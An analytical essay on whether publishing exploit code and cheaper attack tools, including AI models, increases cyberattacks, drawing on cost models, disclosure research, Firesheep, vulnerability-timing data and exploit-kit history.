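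Language models can now do some of this research and writing, which is why the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study expected amateur phishing to increase so much. But the effect depends on how much a criminal can expect to make from each victim. Herley calculated that personalising the emails in the spam campaign would have been profitable only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each one. A model that cost a tenth of a cent per email would be far too expensive for that campaign, although thousands of times cheaper than an hour of minimum-wage work. It would be most useful against people who are worth more to a criminal than a typical spam recipient but not worth an hour of the criminal's time.

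Making attacks cheap also lowers their profits. When many criminals steal the same kind of thing, its price falls, as Herley found with stolen passwords and hijacked computers. One market paid only $100 to $180 for a thousand hijacked machines, or less than 20 cents each. Criminals may also still have to work on each victim to turn stolen access into money. Low profits could drive some attackers away, but the remaining attacks still do harm. An owner can easily spend more than 20 cents' worth of time cleaning up a computer, so the victim's loss, which is the last term in the formula, can stay high even when the criminal gains almost nothing.

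### When cheaper becomes different in kind

Pluralistic's *Automation is Magic* (2022) argues that when attacks suddenly get cheaper, automation is the most common cause. But tools get a little cheaper all the time, and few people who say that cost matters have proposed how far it must fall before the law, or anyone else, should treat an activity differently. One exception comes from American privacy law, in a dispute structured much like the one over attack tools.

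In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements on public roads for 28 days. Anyone on the street could have seen the car, and in the 1980s the Supreme Court had decided that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in such movements. This is the "already available" argument applied to surveillance. Five of the nine justices nevertheless wrote that tracking someone by GPS for that long did violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, and so was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito explained that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following someone for a month cost too much for the police to do it often.

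The justices did not say how much cheaper surveillance had to become before the law should restrict it. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the one before it. To test the rule, they estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow a car for 28 days.

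| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following secretly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Agents' pay makes up nearly all of the cost of the older methods. A beeper cuts the team from five agents to two, but those two still have to drive after the suspect day and night. With GPS, agents work only a few hours, to fit and remove the device. The figures exclude the price of the equipment and the time agents spend studying the results.

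Using a beeper is about 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars, so it passes the tenfold rule. GPS fails because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. These results match the Court's different treatment of the two, but Bankston and Soltani derived the rule from those same cases, so the match is not independent evidence for it. They also report that the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use at the time of the ruling. To follow as many people secretly with teams of five, it would have needed 15,000 agents on duty around the clock, more than the 13,785 it had in total.

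Bankston and Soltani admit that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also expect critics to complain that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, an argument the Supreme Court made in one of the beeper cases. They answer that better policing is welcome, but a sudden and radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to prevent abuse.

Any fixed threshold also handles gradual change poorly. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, criticises privacy law for usually finding either a violation or no violation, when people experience harms of many sizes. The tenfold rule has the same weakness, because it compares each technique with the previous generation. Three successive improvements, each as large as the step from cars to beepers, would make surveillance more than 17 times cheaper without any of them breaking the rule. A court could avoid this by comparing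 costs with those in a fixed year, but it would have to choose the year.

Bankston and Soltani wrote only about tracking people's locations, though they hoped their approach would be useful for other kinds of surveillance. If the cost of an attack tool fell tenfold, it would be reasonable to reassess a risk that people had dismissed because the method was old. The fall in cost can't show how much harm will follow, because cost may not have been what held attackers back.

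## The case that other steps limit attacks

Making one step of an attack easier adds little risk if a different step limits how many attacks succeed. Around 2010, for example, criminals stole huge numbers of banking passwords, many of them with automated tools, but probably took money from only a small fraction of the accounts.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explained that a password let a thief move money out of an American account but not keep it, because the bank could usually reverse the transfer once the customer complained. Thieves therefore relied on money mules, people who accepted the stolen money into their own accounts and sent it on by an irreversible method, such as Western Union. Mules often believed they were doing a real job. A mule who received $9,000 might keep $900 as commission and forward $8,100. When the bank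 took back the $9,000, the mule would lose $8,100 and the thief would keep the $8,100 the mule had sent.

Most mules managed only one transfer. One network of hijacked computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year, and thieves would have needed roughly that many mules to use them all. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated there might be 10,000 stolen passwords for every one the mules could handle. Sellers also asked no more than about 5% of an account's value for its password, which suggests that emptying the account was the hard part. These were only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale. They also thought the banks' own fraud detection might be the main limit on theft.

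On either explanation, a tool that stole passwords twice as fast would mostly have produced more unused passwords. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* applies the same reasoning to defence. A small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud unless passwords became scarce enough to be the bottleneck.

Spammers had a similar weak point. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright followed three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised. Better-written spam would not have helped the sellers find another bank, though the figure doesn't show that payment was limiting their sales at the time.

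Similar but weaker evidence exists for AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, noted that the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, although many people had expected ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to set off a wave of phishing. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not what had limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

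### Which attackers a tool unblocks

The argument came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws. Many commentators assumed that attacks would grow as fast as AI's ability to find flaws. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe replied that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. Most can already get it with simple phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, so they don't need unknown ones, just as the Victorian burglars with crowbars didn't need to pick locks.

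Saxe bases his argument on earlier AI tools. Convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes are nearly free and take no special skill to use. If new capabilities automatically led to attacks, he argues, these tools should have caused a surge in attacks, but criminals adopted them gradually. One reader disagreed and pointed to rising fraud losses. Saxe expects new exploits to spread even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes more skill and equipment than adding AI to a phishing business.

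Saxe proposes three questions to ask about the new models, and they apply equally well to other attack tools:

1. What will attackers try to achieve that they could not achieve before?
2. Which groups of attackers will the tool unblock, and how much more will they accomplish?
3. What habits and organisational obstacles will slow its adoption, and by how much?

In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze (2026) argues from a practitioner's perspective that ransomware crews can get the network access they need by buying a password or using a known flaw in a device that nobody has updated. He still thinks Mythos matters, because it shortens the time between learning of a flaw and having a usable attack. On this account, the added danger falls mainly on organisations that are slow to patch.

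On the second question, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites the security company CrowdStrike's judgement that groups with moderate resources gain most from AI. These groups have enough skill to check and use what a model produces, but previously lacked the staff to work quickly and on a large scale. Leading government hackers could already do most of these things. Beginners often can't spot a model's mistakes, and two ransomware programs had the same encryption flaws because their makers had used templates from the same AI tool. CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups, so it has a stake in this judgement. Murray and colleagues found no such pattern in their nine models.

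### Rate-limiting steps and shifting costs

*The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, explains in more detail why a better tool may produce few extra attacks. It is part of *AI and Cybersecurity*, an early draft of a report the institute is writing with a panel of security experts.

The draft calls a step rate-limiting when attackers gain sharply less from each extra bit of effort they put into it. Suppose AI writes an attacker's scam emails to the employees of one company. The attacker can use the time saved to look for more employees to target, but soon runs out of people whose public profiles contain anything useful for a convincing message. Finding targets is now the limiting step. Later steps can also become limiting, such as using the stolen passwords, moving through the network and laundering the money. Automating the emails therefore shifts the attacker's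 effort to these later steps.

Some steps in an attack were never the bottleneck. One panellist said that government hackers who attack infrastructure are generally held back only by a lack of intelligence about their targets. Technical ability limits them less than it might limit a ransomware group.

Other limits come from outside the chain of steps. Every extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice and block the method. Some attackers also fear retaliation, and one ransomware gang apologised after a partner attacked a children's hospital. Attackers who fear retaliation may not use a cheaper tool even if it would let them easily do more.

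Another panellist's account goes against the strongest version of Saxe's argument. When a cheap exploit appears, ransomware groups all use it at once, and attacks rise sharply. The spike ends a couple of weeks later because the groups have "used up" the vulnerable victims. If that is right, the lack of a cheap exploit limited attacks until one appeared, and then the number of vulnerable victims became the limit. The harm from such a release then depends on how many victims are exposed when it comes out.

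*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats criminals as entrepreneurs and looks at what limits a new kind of cybercrime over a longer period, as it either grows into an industry or stays small. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) sets out this model in six stages. The table applies those stages to the password fraud that Florêncio and Herley described.

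| Stage | What it covers | Password fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before the crime can begin | Online banking that relies on passwords |
| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources that newcomers need | Low, since almost anyone could steal passwords |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first experiments | Software that collects passwords from thousands of computers |
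| Bottlenecks | What slows that growth | Recruiting mules |
| Absence of defenders | Whether anyone can effectively stop the crime | Banks could, and reversed $1.8 million of a $2 million theft from one company |
| Saturation | Hard limits to growth | More thieves competing for a shrinking pool of money |

An attack tool usually lowers the barriers to entry or makes a crime easier to scale up, but the crime will still stay small if a bottleneck remains or the defenders are effective. Hughes and colleagues, whose study of criminal forums found little disruption from AI so far, say that a key obstacle to growth is the difficulty of automating the "boring" work of administration, customer management and turning stolen goods into cash. This model of what limits growth is based on case studies and has no numbers, so it can help identify where the limit might be but can't be used to estimate how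 much a tool would add.

### How much a cheaper step can add

A simple formula gives an upper bound. Suppose a step makes up a share *f* of the cost of an attack. If the step becomes free, each attack costs only 1 − *f* of what it did before, so a fixed budget buys more attacks by this factor:

Attacks after ÷ attacks before = 1 / (1 − *f*)

A group with $100,000 can afford 100 attacks at $1,000 each. If a $100 step becomes free, each attack costs $900 and the group can afford 111. If the free step had cost $900, the group could afford 1,000.

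| Share of cost (*f*) | Most that the number of attacks can multiply |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. The real increase in attacks may be smaller than the formula gives, because the remaining steps can become more expensive as attackers carry out more of them. In the password case, the increase would have been close to zero, because attackers could not have obtained more mules by getting passwords more cheaply.

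For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. On average, preparing the attack software and other materials accounted for 36% of the total cost, and reconnaissance, which means studying the target, accounted for 19%. According to the formula, attackers could then carry out at most about 1.6 times as many attacks if preparation were free, and about 2.2 times as many if reconnaissance were free too.

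Rodriguez and colleagues call any phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources. If a phase at that threshold took no resources, attackers could carry out only 11% more attacks with the same total resources, so a bottleneck by this definition may not limit attacks much. The averages also don't show the large differences between attacks, and the famous cases on the list are not typical of everyday crime.

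The formula assumes a fixed budget. Criminals can't raise money from investors, so they have to fund growth from their profits. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog where Anderson and colleagues summarised their paper, compares this to running a tech startup with the finances of an ice-cream stall. But a small saving can greatly increase a thin profit. If an attack costs $100 and brings in $105, cutting the cost by 10% raises the profit from $5 to $15. A group that reinvests everything can then grow more than three times as fast.

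### Steps that some attackers cannot do at all

The formula also assumes that the attacker can already do every step. The experts in the Google study estimated the cost of the work for a colleague of average skill, who could write the attack software given enough days. Many people could not write it however long they had, so this step would stop them completely, whatever its share of an expert's costs.

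Suppose ten groups can each afford 100 of the $1,000 attacks, for a total of 1,000. Another 40 groups have the same budget and can do everything except the $100 step. Somebody then releases a tool that does this step for free. Attacks by the first ten groups rise by 11%, as the formula predicts, but the other 40 groups can now attack as well, which brings the total to more than 5,500.

Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger from advanced AI lies in steps that were once so expensive or difficult that only well-resourced groups could attempt complex attacks. In biology, the need for laboratory skill may be a barrier of this kind.

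Three checks help to show whether automating a step that blocks some attackers would matter. The first is whether they can pay someone else to do it. Hughes and colleagues describe a criminal economy in which some groups specialise in breaking into systems and others rent out networks of hijacked computers. Attackers with the money and contacts can pay for a step they can't do, so it adds to their costs but doesn't stop them.

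Automating one step also helps attackers less if another step still blocks them. If the 40 groups had no way to launder money, the free tool would not have helped them. That may be why beginners get less from AI than mid-level groups, which often lack only one or two things. The newcomers may also already be doing harm in some other way. If a gang gives up phishing to use a new exploit, the added harm is only the difference between the harm the two cause.

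### When the limit moves

The usual reply is that automation won't stop at one step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can now help with several steps of an attack. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI helped most with getting into a system, running the attacker's code there and doing the final damage, although the estimates varied widely.

AI is changing non-technical steps as well. CSIS describes North Koreans who get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to create the identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work itself, sometimes in three or four jobs at once. CSIS also cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from reconnaissance to copying out the data. That degree of automation was still unusual in spring 2026. In a breach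 of nine Mexican government agencies, one person used AI to work much faster but directed every stage.

Under the cost formula, the effect of automating a step depends on which steps are already automated. A group with $100,000 can afford 100 attacks that cost $1,000 each. If each attack has four steps that cost $250 each, the group can afford 133 attacks when one step is free, 200 when two are free and 400 when three are. The first tool adds 33 attacks and the third adds 200, even though each tool saves $250 per attack. Once the fourth step is free, cost no longer limits the group. Someone could therefore be right that the first release is minor and badly wrong to say the same of the third. The Golden Gate draft likewise predicts a large effect once AI can handle all the rate-limiting steps of an attack together.

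Economists disagree similarly about bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises Jones's argument that research steps which are hard to improve will limit how much AI adds to the production of ideas. It also describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

How soon this happens for computer attacks is hard to estimate from the separate steps. An attack succeeds only if every phase does, so analysts often multiply the chances of success for each phase. Anterola and colleagues did this for attacks that take over an organisation's central network controls and got 8.4%. For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, they used test results for the whole attack to estimate a 60% chance, about seven times higher. They treat the difference as an open question and use the higher figure in their estimates of harm.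 Because the two figures differ so much, a low result from multiplying separate estimates is weak evidence that one difficult phase will keep the whole attack rare.

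## The case that release helps defenders, and the data on exploit timing

Defenders can use published attack tools too. Security staff practise with them and run them against their own company's systems to see whether an attack would succeed. Working code also makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss a reported flaw as theoretical. Once the code is public, customers can also see the problem and press the vendor to fix it.

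Public code also helps defenders recognise an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a way to turn published proofs of concept into rules for finding intrusions in logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, a proof of concept was public a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. Defenders could in principle have had rules about three weeks sooner, though attackers could read the same code during that time.

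### Full and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long disagreed about how much to publish about a flaw and when. Under full disclosure, whoever finds the flaw publishes all the details immediately, sometimes with an exploit, even if no patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and normally waits for a patch before publishing.

Bhattacharya's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a seminar note, summarises the usual arguments about when to disclose a flaw. Waiting gives vendors time to write a patch and users time to install it before attacks begin. Publishing immediately encourages vendors to write better software and warns security professionals of the danger. Supporters of full disclosure also worry that a vendor under no public pressure will leave the flaw unpatched, and that criminals may find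 it themselves.

In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby modelled disclosure as a game and showed that people who only want to minimise their own losses may rationally choose to publish everything. They also worked out conditions under which this is good for society, so whether it is good in a given case depends on the facts and can't be settled by theory alone.

People arguing about exploit code often confuse publishing it before a patch exists, when users can do little to protect themselves, with publishing it afterwards, when the remaining victims are people who haven't installed the patch. Nguyen Jang's Exchange program came out about a week after Microsoft's patch, so evidence about code released before a patch doesn't show whether GitHub was right to remove the program.

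### Firesheep

The best example of an attack tool that pushed companies to act is Firesheep, a Firefox extension that Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released in October 2010. At the time, many websites encrypted the user's password at login but nothing after that. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie that identified a logged-in user and use it to take over the account. With Firesheep, this took only a double-click on the victim's name.

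Butler's announcement, *Firesheep* (2010), called the weakness "a widely known problem that has been talked about to death". Other tools could already exploit it, and website owners could have prevented it with HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and had existed since 1994. A talk by Butler and Gallagher, also called *Firesheep* (2010), reported 919,997 downloads of the extension by early December. Firesheep therefore added almost nothing to what experts could do, but it made the attack available to people with little technical knowledge.

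Companies responded quickly. Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that Hotmail, fourteen years after its launch, had announced optional encryption, and that GitHub, Dropbox and two other services had taken steps to protect their users. Facebook began offering HTTPS as an option in January 2011 (Rice, *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, 2011). SiliconANGLE's *Facebook HTTPS Now Works, but Forgot SSL Authentication* (2011) put that at three years after the weakness became widely known and three months after Firesheep.

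The timing suggests that Firesheep mattered, though some sites were already adopting encryption. Gmail had turned it on for everyone in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep's release. Other sites might have done the same without Firesheep, but later.

A full repair took much longer than the first response. Facebook announced in *Secure browsing by default* (2013) that all users now had HTTPS by default, almost three years after Firesheep. Until the company began switching people over, only about 35% had turned it on themselves. Facebook had to get outside developers to upgrade their apps, some mobile phones couldn't fully support encryption, and the extra connection steps could add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta.

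Most users therefore remained exposed on open networks long after the attack became easy. The downloads don't show how many accounts people hijacked, and Butler had somewhat overstated the threat, according to Krebs on Security (2010). One known victim was the actor Ashton Kutcher. According to *HTTPS enabled by default nice one Twitter*, somebody at a TED conference took over his Twitter account on the venue's Wi-Fi and posted a message in favour of encryption.

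Unlike many attack tools, Firesheep exploited a weakness that a few companies could fix for hundreds of millions of people by changing their own servers, and those companies cared about bad publicity. Bad publicity for Facebook would have achieved much less if each user had needed to replace a piece of equipment.

### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a general account of when publishing helps defenders more than attackers. How much attackers benefit depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other anyway, and on whether they can use it.

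The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have worked it out alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone", and who falls into it depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea may help very capable attackers, who can write the code themselves, while finished code is more useful to less capable people. In the extreme case, which Shevlane and Dafoe name after script kiddies, a release can help almost anyone below expert level.

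Defenders benefit from a release only if they can use the knowledge it contains and didn't already have it. Somebody also has to work on a solution, a good solution has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone at risk at a reasonable cost.

Software often meets these conditions. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw without help, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

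Biology may be different because knowing how to make a virus doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. Weaknesses in physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better defenses, such as bunkers.

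Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had too readily borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. Some attacks that use AI can't be fixed with a software patch. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, an attack that works because people trust voices they recognise.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common version of the "already available" argument, in which researchers say that another group will soon publish the same thing or that earlier papers contain most of it. They want each researcher to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule, because otherwise every researcher can justify publishing by pointing to the others. But it doesn't measure the risk that one release adds, which can be close to zero even if everyone would have been safer had nobody published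 anything.

The contrast between software and biology also obscures large differences in how quickly software gets patched. Companies took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP, according to Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*. If a patch takes years to reach most machines, it protects few of them in time.

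### What Kenna and Cyentia measured

Kenna sold a service that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. Kenna collected data on fixes and attacks, and commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse the data. Two of the resulting reports are about the timing of exploit code.

*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, found evidence of attacks on 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. It tracked those 473 until the middle of 2020, and most saw very little activity. Among the three-quarters with the least activity, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on a typical flaw. Only about 6% of the 473 were attacked in at least one organisation in 100.

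Organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half their affected machines, and about five months to fix 80%. Attackers needed about two and a half months to reach half the organisations they would eventually target. Defenders were ahead for six of the 15 months that the researchers compared.

When someone had published exploit code before the patch, attacks came 47 days earlier on average, and defenders were ahead for only three of the 15 months. The researchers offered three possible explanations and tested them in Volume 7, using 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and records from nearly 500 organisations. In this larger dataset, the average shift was 98 days and the median was 90. The researchers warned against relying too much on the exact figure, because it grew with the length of the period they examined.

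Organisations fixed flaws more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch. They took an average of 63 days, against 53 when the patch came first, and needed 112 days to fix half of the affected machines, against 97. These figures don't support the claim that early code leads to earlier fixes, which could have helped defenders even though attacks also came sooner.

*Early code leads to earlier detection.* Perhaps defenders were noticing attacks sooner, rather than attackers moving faster. Security products recognise many attacks by signatures, patterns that somebody has to write, and public code could make that easier. If signatures were revealing attacks already under way, detections should jump on the day a signature comes out. For 17% of flaws, the first detection did come that day, but those first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity, most of which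 built up slowly over the following months. Signatures also tended to appear later when the code came before the patch, perhaps because the early release had disrupted the usual coordination.

The researchers couldn't reject the explanation that early code helps attackers start sooner, and they found further support for it. About a third of the exploited flaws had public exploit code, and these saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine, the difference was nearly 30 times.

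The same dataset shows that public code is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. About one in five of the flaws with public code had recorded attacks, compared with about one in 40 of the rest. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code that Kenna had found.

### Whether the code caused the attacks

Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute ruled out two alternative hypotheses, though they wrote that they had "ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift". Several others are still consistent with the data.

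Attackers and researchers are interested in the same flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public code for about 44% of code-injection flaws, which often let an attacker take control of a machine, but for only about 10% of a less attractive type. The types with the most public code were easy to exploit and had serious effects, which also makes them useful to criminals.

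Flaws with public exploit code could be attacked far more often than other flaws even if attackers ignored the code, because researchers may publish code mostly for flaws that attackers already favor. Suppose that, of 1,000 flaws, 100 are attractive to attackers and receive 1,000 attacks each, while the other 900 receive ten each. If researchers publish code for 70 of the attractive flaws and 30 of the others, flaws with code would average 703 attacks and flaws without it 43, a ratio of about 16.

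Restricting the comparison to flaws that let attackers run commands remotely removes some of this problem, but the affected software still varies in how widely it is used and how easy it is to attack. In Volume 6, the researchers acknowledged needing to account for other factors. They also thought that code probably clustered around patches because everyone realised at the same time that a flaw was important.

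Some researchers may publish exploit code because they know attacks have started, so attacks could also lead to releases. In the same study, attacks began before the code came out for about 21% of the exploited flaws.

Kenna's figures came from sensors that counted attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded, including attempts against software the target didn't have. Companies also hire testers to attack their systems, and those testers use public exploit code. Some of the attack activity after a release is therefore the defensive use that supporters of release predict.

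The 98-day shift has a different problem, because the researchers counted the days from the patch. Suppose exploit code for two flaws comes out on 1 March and attacks on both begin on 1 April. One vendor issued its patch on 15 February and the other on 15 April. Counting from the patch, attacks began 45 days after it for the first flaw and 14 days before it for the second. Attacks on the second flaw look 59 days faster only because its patch came out 59 days later. Flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch probably include many with slow vendors, so part of the 98-day shift may reflect slow patching.

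Late patches may also explain the slower fixes, since organisations usually can't fix a flaw until the vendor releases a patch. The researchers said their result undermined the claim that early code brings quicker patches from vendors, but they had measured how fast customers fixed their machines. They did not test whether releasing code prompts vendors to act, which was the effect Firesheep was meant to have.

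Kenna also had a commercial interest in the answer. It advised companies to fix flaws with public exploit code first, and a finding that such flaws are dangerous made that advice more valuable. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Kenna's customers probably patched faster than organisations that didn't pay for help.

Other studies are less vulnerable to the problem of attractive flaws. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret and found that attacks on them grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. Because they compared the same flaws before and after disclosure, differences between flaws can't explain the growth. In *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2012) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed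 to a limited group, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. Both studies concern information about flaws more than working code, but they make it hard to believe that attackers learn nothing from publication.

The evidence favours keeping exploit code private while a vendor is working on a patch. The size of the harm is uncertain, but Kenna and Cyentia found none of the benefits they tested for. The case for publishing is stronger when a vendor refuses to act, because waiting for a patch may then take years, as it did with unencrypted websites.

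### Code released after the patch

Most exploit code is released after the patch. The chart of release dates in Volume 6 shows about 24% of the code coming out before the patch, though the text says about a third. Both volumes suggest leaving more time between the patch and the code, and the later one asks whether people should publish exploits at all.

The 98-day comparison doesn't support that broader suggestion, since it shows only that attacks came later relative to the patch when the code was released after it. The 15-fold difference doesn't support it either, because the flaws with public code included both those whose code came out before the patch and those whose code came out after. To learn how post-patch code affects attacks, researchers would have to compare similar patched flaws with and without it.

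Delaying the release of exploit code gives people time to patch. At the pace measured in Volume 6, nearly all affected machines would still be unpatched if the code were released on the same day as the patch, and about half would be if it were released a month later. But a delay protects people only if attackers can't write the exploit themselves in the meantime. In open-source software, the developers' fix is often visible before the official announcement. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found a median gap of 18 days across 26,803 flaws. An attacker may be able to build an exploit from the fix, and AI is making that easier.

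The two kinds of release are hard to separate in newer data, partly because the dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first set of measurements were the dates when someone published exploit code. In those cases, anyone using the data to test whether published code leads to attacks would have found a perfect match, because the two dates were the same. After the correction, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Most of the remaining dates were when a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack.

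With that caution, recent figures suggest that published code has grown faster than exploitation. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported 76% more public proof-of-concept code in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that newly exploited flaws equalled 2.7% of those published in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, although their number rose by 10% in that last half-year.

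VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. It also found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026, so the gangs using them must have had code from somewhere else.

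Many attacks also begin on or before the day a flaw is officially published, so code released after that day cannot have started them. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in 2025, 28.96% were attacked on or before that day (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) cautions that the publication date is only a rough guide to when defenders learned of these flaws, because some had appeared in public advisories earlier. Code released later could still have brought in more attackers.

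The most useful recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with 26 large firms outside China that didn't yet have access. The Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws after the launch. The share with public exploit code stayed about the same, so the number of flaws with such code rose by about two-thirds. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

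Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer them the most. If so, exploit code for an unattractive flaw adds little, which is consistent with the argument about limiting steps. The estimates rule out a doubling of exploitation but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. They also count each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000, so a single release that let criminals attack thousands of companies would hardly affect the total.

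## What exploit kits and public attack tools changed

Exploit kits mostly contained exploits for flaws that were already public, so they could let more attackers hit more machines without anyone discovering a new flaw.

### How the business worked

The first kit on record, WebAttacker, appeared on the Russian underground market in 2006. It cost $20 and came with technical support, according to Chen and Li's *Evolution of Exploit Kits*, a 2015 paper from the security company Trend Micro. A more polished rival, MPack, sold for $1,000 later that year. Customers installed these early kits on their own servers.

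Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, was also available as a service. Its author, Dmitry Fedotov, known as Paunch, ran the servers and kept the exploits up to date. Customers only had to choose which malware to install on victims' computers and find a way to bring in visitors.

Some services bought web traffic from other criminals for between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits and sent it to a Blackhole server. Their customers paid for infected computers and supplied the software to put on them.

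The security firm Group-IB, which investigated Paunch, reported that he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. It said the kit cost $500 a month on Paunch's server, or $700 for three months on the customer's own. At those prices, only about 100 to 200 customers at a time would bring in $50,000 a month, so most of the 1,000 had probably stopped subscribing or paid less.

### How much malware came through kits

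Grier, Ballard and colleagues made the most thorough measurement from this period in *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012). They studied drive-by downloads, in which a web page attacks a visitor's browser and installs malicious software. They got about 77,000 web addresses that led to such attacks from Google's Safe Browsing service, and added a public feed of addresses known to lead to kits. From these sites they collected more than 10,000 malicious programs, ran them on a sealed-off test network, and sorted them into families by behaviour.

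More than 47% of the websites that sent visitors to an attack led to an exploit kit. Blackhole accounted for 28% and the next largest kit, Incognito, for 10%. Another 49% led straight to a malicious file, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved, so the true share may be much higher. According to the paper's summary, nine kits accounted for 92% of the malicious addresses, but this doesn't match the paper's detailed counts and seems to include the files that couldn't be linked to a kit.

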